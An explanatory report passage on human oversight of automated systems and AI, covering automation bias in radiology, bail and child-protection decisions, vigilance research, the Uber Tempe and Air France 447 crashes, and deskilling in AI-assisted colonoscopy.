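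A record of how often people follow advice doesn't show whether they rely on it too much or too little. A clinician who rejects a third of the machine's flags may be ignoring good advice or catching false alarms. Which error people make also seems to depend on the kind of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where somebody could in principle know the right answer at the time. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do, where even the best method often fails and users see it fail.

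### Radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how 227 radiologists used AI predictions and clinical histories when assessing chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probability for each condition and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

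The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and slowed them by about 4%. Their probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, so they had not ignored it. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average concealed gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it put the chance of disease close to zero, and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own even though both came from the same X-ray. To measure the weights, the researchers used a version of Bayes' rule based on the logarithm of the odds:

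new log-odds = d × own log-odds + b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

Someone who combines independent evidence correctly has b = d = 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were d = 0.88 for their own assessment and b = 0.26 for the AI's evidence, which therefore had about a quarter of its proper influence. With these weights, the clinician who should move from 20% to 60% would reach only 32%.

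If she and the software had read the same scan, the right answer would be 27%, close to her 32%. Giving the software's figure too little weight can therefore partly offset double counting, but it cannot help when double counting moves an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 5% of patients have a condition. A radiologist reads an X-ray and puts the chance at 50%, then sees that the AI puts it at 30%. If she treats the AI's figure as fresh evidence, she raises her estimate, because 30% is far above 5%. But the AI's figure is also lower than her own reading of the same image, which may be a reason to lower her estimate.

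Agarwal and colleagues grouped the radiologists' assessments by how this mistake would affect each one. The last column shows how the AI changed the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' verdict. The gap averaged about 22 percentage points across the whole experiment.

| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of assessments | Change in the gap when radiologists saw the AI |
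|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Moves it the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Moves it the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The gains in a quarter of assessments almost exactly offset the losses in the rest. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital would do best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. For one common finding, they estimate that even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists should handle only about half of the cases, mostly without the AI. That advice holds only if the errors persist. The radiologists saw fifty examples of the AI's output before they began, but the experiment did not test whether longer training or more experience would reduce the errors. It also used an algorithm from 2019.

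The radiologists in this experiment gave the AI too little weight, but others have followed wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
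|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, noted that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI. The radiologists may have made some of the mistakes in the last column even without it. Their introduction to the system was also unusual, because they saw a run of entirely correct suggestions just before a set in which 30% were wrong.

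AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in July 2026 by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also examined these images slightly less when using it. On 14 healthy cases that the tool falsely marked, readers did better with the tool, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% unaided.

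For these readers, a missing mark was more dangerous than a false one, probably because readers can examine a mark and reject it. The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 test cases, so the study shows how readers respond to errors but not how often errors would affect a screening service.

False marks by an AI can mislead inexperienced readers of medical scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings.

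Evidence from routine work is harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or started checking it less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but missed clots could have risen modestly without a detectable effect on mortality. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

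### Call screeners in child protection

Reviewers can more easily catch a machine's mistakes when they have information it lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible child neglect or abuse needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have had a tool that gives most reports a score from 1 to 20. The tool predicts whether the authorities will later remove a child from the home or receive another report about the child. If the predicted risk of removal scores 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

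A technical fault later caused some database queries to return zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from wrong information. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them, and the scores displayed, with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The workers had heard the call and could consult the county's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes their better decisions to this access, because the records still held the correct history that the tool had misread. A radiologist who reads the same image as the software has no second source unless she also has the patient's history.

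The study's encouraging result applies to a particular kind of error. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed score with the score a working tool would have produced, not with what happened to the children. Workers who notice that a score ignores a family's history may not notice when a correctly calculated score is misleading. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The fault was not randomly assigned, so the affected cases may have differed from the others in ways that influenced the decisions.

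### Judges and bail

Evidence from bail courts is less favourable to overrides. Many American states use algorithms to predict whether a defendant will commit an offence or fail to appear in court if released before trial, and judges can override the algorithm's recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated that 90% of judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

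These figures cover only the judges' overrides, not all their decisions. They suggest that banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' decisions worse. A court that wanted to let only the best judges override would need enough past overrides from each judge to tell skill from luck, and would have to persuade the rest to accept the restriction. Studying what the successful judges notice might be more useful, because other judges could learn to notice it too.

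A recommendation can also change a judge's decision without giving her new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides* that this happened even though the algorithm's predictions had not changed. A judge who already has the risk prediction learns nothing more about the defendant from a recommendation based on it, so under Bayes' rule she has no reason to change her mind. Albright suggests that recommendations change how much a judge stands to lose by making certain decisions. For example, a judge may find it easier to release someone when she can say that the official advice supported it.

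How readily judges follow mistaken advice may also depend on whether it is too lenient or too harsh. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had made some recommended sentences too short or too long. Judges tended to accept recommendations that were too lenient for violent offences but discount those that were too harsh.

### What counts as a correct decision

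A shop can measure its profit, although its sales records miss some demand. In medicine, child protection and the courts, however, people often disagree about what the right decision was, or cannot observe it. Agarwal and colleagues used the specialists' opinion as their benchmark because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Where such a test exists, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease. The child-protection tool predicts removal from the home, among other outcomes, but removal is a decision by officials and may not match how much danger the child was in.

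Court records have the same gap as those of a lender that refuses an applicant. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. The outcomes for released defendants are known, but judges released them because they seemed safer. Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to estimate accuracy from these incomplete records.

Fairness raises a further difficulty, because a decision can be accurate by the developer's standard and still be unlawful. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, give the example of a hiring system, which the developer may have built to satisfy a statistical measure of fairness. But someone who oversees the system to protect applicants' rights has to apply European non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. When the fair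 decision is uncertain, it is also hard to show that the overseer was wrong to follow the machine.

A reviewer can reduce errors overall while widening the gap between groups. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly marks 20 of every 100 honest claimants in one group as suspected of fraud, and 10 of every 100 in another. A reviewer who clears half of the wrongly marked claimants in each group leaves 10 and 5, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 5. Another reviewer clears half in the second group but only a fifth in the first. She leaves 16 and 5, so the gap grows to 11. Both groups have fewer wrongly suspected people than before, so her overall accuracy looks good. The agency will notice the problem only if it calculates her correction rate separately for each group.

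### An experiment with fair and unfair advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct unfair AI recommendations (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Germany and Italy add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict how applicants for a job or a loan would perform. The "generic" AI favoured men and Germans, and used gender and nationality among other characteristics, while the "fair" AI used neither gender nor nationality.

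Then 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some had advice from the fair AI and some had advice from the generic AI. They earned more if the applicants they chose had done well. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the advice only weakly. Even when the AI's overall grades for the two applicants were two points apart, the professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

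Professionals rejected the AI's advice nearly half the time, including useful advice, but unfair advice still affected which applicants they chose. Working alone, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. A small push in the same direction on every choice was enough to change which group did better overall.

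The fair AI did not reduce the effect of people's own preferences either. Those who had said that they preferred applicants of one gender or nationality tended to choose them, about as strongly with either AI as without one. The experiment used short profiles and small payments, so real recruiters with interviews to consider might behave differently. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for more guidance on when to override the AI. An employer who wants staff to correct unfair advice may therefore have to tell them what counts as unfair and make clear that correcting it is part of the job.

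### Explanations, confidence displays and judging first

In an article by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested several remedies for automation bias, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His study did not test these remedies, but other research gives some idea of how they might work.

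Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists probabilities, but this did not prevent the two errors. Predictions close to zero improved the radiologists' decisions, but the AI alone did better still on those cases. A hospital that showed radiologists only these predictions would therefore be paying for a reading that made the result worse than the AI's alone. Helping radiologists judge their own accuracy may be more promising. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis in which radiologists who judged it more realistically gained more from the AI.

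Explaining a machine's advice may not be enough to help people judge it. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment could see how much each characteristic, including gender, had contributed to an applicant's grade, and the generic AI still influenced them. No group received advice without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped a little. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped users understand the system but not judge whether its output was correct. In Berger and colleagues' pooled experiments, explanations were associated with better results only where people also received feedback. Judges and caseworkers often get feedback years later, if at all.

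An explanation might be more useful if it showed the reviewer which evidence the machine had used. If the clinician in the first example could see that the software had responded to the same faint shadow, she would have reason to discount the flag. In Allegheny County, a list of the records behind each score might have shown the zeros to workers who had not thought to look them up. These studies did not test either idea directly.

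Accountability can change behaviour without improving it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing re-election. Just before an election, when the public watches their decisions more closely, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards, and rates of defendants' misconduct before trial barely changed.

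Another approach makes people think about a case before they accept the advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes such "cognitive forcing" designs as an attempt to reduce over-reliance, citing Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). In a simple version, the reviewer records her own judgement before she sees the machine's. This should help against anchoring, because the clinician has recorded her 20% before the flag appears.

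Recording an answer before seeing the machine's advice also makes a clinician's errors easier to tell apart. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies that used this order, because the first and final answers show how each clinician responded to the advice. A change from right to wrong after bad advice suggests automation bias, while sticking to a wrong answer after good advice suggests neglect. Without a first answer, researchers have to guess whether the advice led to the error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee doctors, counted any response that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, but a trainee could have made the same mistake unaided.

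A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the machine's advice still does not know how much of the machine's evidence she has already used, so she may count it twice. In one version of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists assessed each case first without the AI and then with it. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality. This version was small and not designed to test the remedy, but its results do not suggest that judging first prevents double counting. Writing down an answer may also make people more reluctant to change it. That would help reviewers like those in Dratsch's study, who followed wrong suggestions, but harm reviewers like those in Agarwal's, who already gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

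The main drawback of requiring a full unaided reading first is the time it takes. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment spent about 2.8 minutes on a patient, and a hospital with this requirement cannot use the AI to shorten that reading. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists followed a lighter version, reading the image before switching on the software's marks, but the trial did not test that step separately. Checking the marks also takes time. In the Nottingham study, readers took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none.

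Staff and patients may also judge a design by something other than its accuracy. In a survey at the end of Agarwal's experiment, only 13% of radiologists thought the AI was unlikely to be helpful in practice, although it had not improved their average accuracy. They might also dislike a step that improved their decisions, since they would notice the extra work but seldom the mistakes it prevented. Patients have even less information for judging accuracy. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a person is involved, and warns that a doctor's approval can raise their trust in a diagnosis without making it more accurate.

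## Watching a running machine and taking over from it

Unlike a radiologist who reads scans with an AI and makes a decision about every patient, someone who watches an autopilot or a chemical plant may have nothing to decide for weeks. The machine acts continuously, and their job is to notice when it goes wrong and take control, sometimes within seconds.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this job is so hard. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. To take over, she needs practised manual skills, a working knowledge of the plant and a sense of what it is doing at that moment. Operators acquire these by running the plant, but the machine now does that. When she has to step in, something unusual has probably happened, so she needs more skill than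 operators used to need on an ordinary shift. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Suppose the bakery buys an oven that sets its own heat and steam. In the first year, a baker who worked the old oven by hand can still rescue a batch. Five years later she is out of practice, and her replacement has never baked a batch by hand.

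Bainbridge supported only some steps of her argument with data. She cited studies in which experienced operators moved a plant smoothly to a new setting in a few actions, while novices made it swing around the target. She also cited experiments on attention for her claim that nobody can watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. But she gave no source for her claim that physical skills decay with disuse. Her point about checking rests on reasoning alone. If a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for rejecting any of its decisions.

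Bainbridge also noticed that a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it. If the oven's door seal begins to leak, the controller burns more gas and the display stays at 230 degrees. The baker sees nothing wrong until the burners reach their limit and the temperature drops with a batch inside. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor themselves for unusual changes, such as the rise in gas use, and to fail obviously.

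### Attention during a long watch

Wartime radar operators missed faint signals late in a watch. Norman Mackworth (1948) studied this problem in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. He asked people to watch a clock hand that moved one step a second but jumped two steps about 12 times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and then their performance changed little for the rest of the two hours.

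Mackworth's watchers missed more signals as time went on, but they still caught nearly three quarters at the end. The experiment does not fully support Bainbridge's claim that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible". However, the watchers had a signal every two or three minutes, while an operator of a reliable plant may wait months for a fault.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later work by Wolfe's group traced much of this increase to people requiring more evidence before they reported a target.

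People can also pay less attention to a machine when it is reliable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a simplified computer cockpit while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with most faults. People caught about 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability kept changing, compared with about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. But people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the faults.

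The faults were therefore easy enough to see, but people with other work had stopped looking. Spending less time on a gauge that somebody else is watching is sensible and usually does no harm. Telling operators to try harder is unlikely to help much if they still have the other tasks to do.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. The more of a task the machine did, the better the routine results were and the worse people performed when it failed. This decline in performance was most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the bread shop, that is the step from a forecast to a proposed order. Many of the experiments used simple laboratory tasks, so Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about applying such models to complex workplaces are relevant here too.

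### How far a machine travels during a handover

A car moving at 30 metres a second, or 108 kilometres an hour, covers 150 metres if its driver takes five seconds to take over. If she then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, the car travels another 30²/(2 × 7), or about 64 metres, before it stops.

| Who brakes | Delay before braking | Distance covered during the delay | Total distance to stop |
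|---|---|---|---|
| The car, at once | 0 seconds | 0 metres | 64 metres |
| A driver who is already driving | 1.5 seconds | 45 metres | 109 metres |
| A driver the car has called back | 5 seconds | 150 metres | 214 metres |
| A driver who needs longer to understand the scene | 10 seconds | 300 metres | 364 metres |

If the car alerts the driver 150 metres from an obstacle, it reaches the obstacle at full speed just as she takes control. It would be safer if the car started braking while alerting her. These figures also assume that the car detects the problem and alerts her. If it doesn't, the delay before she takes control starts only when she notices the problem herself.

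She also has to understand the situation, which can take much longer than grasping a steering wheel. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once has to act without that knowledge.

For this reason, Bainbridge matched the response to the speed of the failure. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. An operator who can leave the process alone for several minutes has time to work out what is wrong. If she has less time, she may manage by using responses she has practised until they are automatic. A failure that develops within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thought nobody should build the plant.

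### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. One operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

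| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software repeatedly changes its classification, discarding her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an imminent collision but holds back its response for one second |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

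The operator had repeatedly looked down at her phone during the trip, and she looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber's engineers had made her attention the only real protection. Their software did not allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. They relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but the car gave her no warning during that second. They had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever their own system was driving.

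The car was travelling at about 19 metres a second and was more than 100 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her. It needed about 27 metres to stop, so an alert at first detection would have left the operator about four seconds to look up and brake. However, if a car sounded an alert for every object it could not classify, its operator would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

Uber had weakened the protection further. It had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and its supervisors rarely looked at the camera recordings of operators. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

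### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected while the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The crew knew at once that it had disconnected and had more than four minutes to respond, according to the final report of the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2012).

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The captain was on his rest break. One of the two co-pilots took control and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Valid speed readings soon returned, but the crew never recognised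 the stall, and the aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

The crew did not follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which calls for holding a known nose angle and engine thrust. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, although it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control.

The aircraft's design made the situation harder to understand. The crew received no direct message that the speed readings disagreed. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the pilot then lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

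Air France had not trained the co-pilots to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude, and it had only just begun to replace the type of probe that iced up. As in Bainbridge's argument, the crew had to take over when the instruments were failing and in conditions where they almost never flew by hand. Better training would probably have helped, but we can't tell from the accident whether it would have been enough against such confusing warnings.

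### Do people lose skills they stop using?

Accidents like these are too rare to show how much skill people lose. Colonoscopy gives researchers more to measure. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

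*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. The study compared the three months or so before the centres introduced AI with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

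| Examinations | Patients | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI, as if waiting for it to mark something.

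The study did not randomly assign doctors or centres to receive AI, so other changes could explain the result. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that a heavier workload could have left doctors rushed or tired. A record of how long doctors spent looking for growths would have helped to test this, but the researchers did not have one.

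Detection was also lower with AI than it had been before anyone used AI, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Detection could fall both with and without AI because workload or patients changed, or because of a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

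Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits. In a letter also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and focus on other tasks instead. They think this becomes dangerous only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to establish whether the effect was real.

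Later evidence has not confirmed the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres 28.3% of the time before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors found them more often with AI, and their rate afterwards did not differ significantly from their rate at the start.

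This result does not rule out a modest loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the lower end of the 95% interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also note that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. A harmful habit could have faded before the Norwegian researchers tested the doctors.

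A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in this respect, because its doctors worked both with and without AI throughout. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years and compared 4,712 matched patients. Detection without AI did not decline, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers said that studies of deskilling had differed too much in length, participants and methods to allow a definite conclusion.

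The evidence is stronger when people have long used a tool that does the whole task. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes accountants who lost an automated system after more than a decade of using it and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. It also describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding exercise. Those prompted to use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the exercise afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. They had learned less of a new skill rather than lost an old one, which is closer to Bainbridge's concern about operators who never run the plant themselves.

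### Practice, rotation and other remedies

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that was impractical, having them practise on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so she also wanted operators taught general ways of solving problems. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

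Van de Sande and colleagues recommend similar practice for doctors, with scheduled periods of work or simulation without AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that organisations should require such practice instead of relying on individuals' good intentions. Research in aviation gives some support for regular practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that those with less recent practice, particularly on long-haul fleets, flew less precisely by hand.

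Practice alone may not be enough, however. The Polish doctors performed 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, far more practice than any of these proposals is likely to provide, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal a decline. Practising on a simulator avoids the harm that practising on real patients can cause. If AI raises detection by 4 percentage points, switching it off for a tenth of patients means missing an adenoma in about 4 of every 1,000 patients overall.

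Rotation deals with tiredness more directly. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. But each new watcher has to learn what the process is doing, and Bainbridge's operators arrived up to half an hour early to do that. Changing over every half-hour could therefore leave the person on watch alert but poorly informed. Rotation suits a task like Mackworth's, in which each signal can be judged on its own, better than a plant whose current state depends on the past hour. Overlapping shifts would help but would require more staff.

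A camera can check whether a driver is looking at the road and warn her if she looks away. This might well have prevented the crash in Tempe, where nobody was checking the recordings as the operator drove. But a driver who is watching the road may still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but when the car failed to respond to an obstacle, 21 of them hit it while looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it.

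Designers can also give people more of the task to do. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people took manual control of an automated task for ten minutes in the middle of a session. They caught more of the automation's failures after it resumed. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the improvement probably came from renewed attention.

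The best amount of automation also depends on the workload. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. A system could take over tasks as its operator became busier, but a badly timed change could cause confusion. She warns that people need time to switch between watching and controlling, and must always know which tasks the computer is doing.

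Alarms are usually better than people at detecting rare faults that engineers can specify in advance. Bainbridge recommended them for this reason, but asked who would notice if the alarm itself failed. Many alarms sounding together can also overwhelm an operator. Automatic shutdown depends less on the operator's attention than the other available remedies, but an aircraft in flight cannot use it.

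### When automation is still safer

A machine that weakens people's skills can still be worth having. If G is the gain in detection when a tool is working, L is the loss when it is missing, and u is the share of cases in which it is missing, then:

overall gain = (1 − u)G − uL

In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) studied more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, some of which they had selected at random to receive AI devices. Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at hospitals that adopted the devices and fell slightly at the others, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (2026).

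Suppose a tool adds 4 points when it works and doctors lose 6 points without it, as the Polish study would imply if AI caused the whole fall. Patients as a group are still better off unless the tool is missing for more than 40% of examinations. If it is missing for only 1%, the overall gain is 3.9 points. The 4-point and 6-point figures come from different countries and kinds of study, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that occasional outages are a weak reason to reject a helpful tool in colonoscopy. A hospital that used the tool for only half its patients would have more reason to worry.

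In aviation, a single failed handover can kill hundreds of people. Suppose automation prevents ten crashes over some period, but pilots who rarely fly by hand crash three aircraft after it hands control to them. The airline is still safer with automation. If regular practice at flying by hand would have saved two of those three aircraft, that practice is also worth paying for, even though automation prevents ten crashes. Flying has become much safer as cockpits have become more automated, but engines, weather radar and training have improved over the same decades, so researchers cannot credit automation with the whole gain.

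Engineers can avoid part of the problem by having the machine monitor the person. With automatic emergency braking, the driver does the ordinary driving and the car brakes only when a collision is close, so she stays in practice and aware of the road. *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (Cicchino, 2017) found that cars with both systems had about half as many crashes into the vehicle ahead as similar cars without them.

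## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with software tools, and its user can take part at several points. Suppose the supermarket wants its tills to record when each product sells out, so that the bread forecasts can allow for customers who find an empty shelf. The supermarket's developer types an instruction to a coding agent. The agent reads the existing program and proposes a plan, which she can accept, change or reject. As it works, it asks her permission for actions such as installing a package or altering the sales database. She can interrupt it at any time, perhaps to make it use a copy of the database instead. When it finishes, it submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews before merging them into the shop's program.

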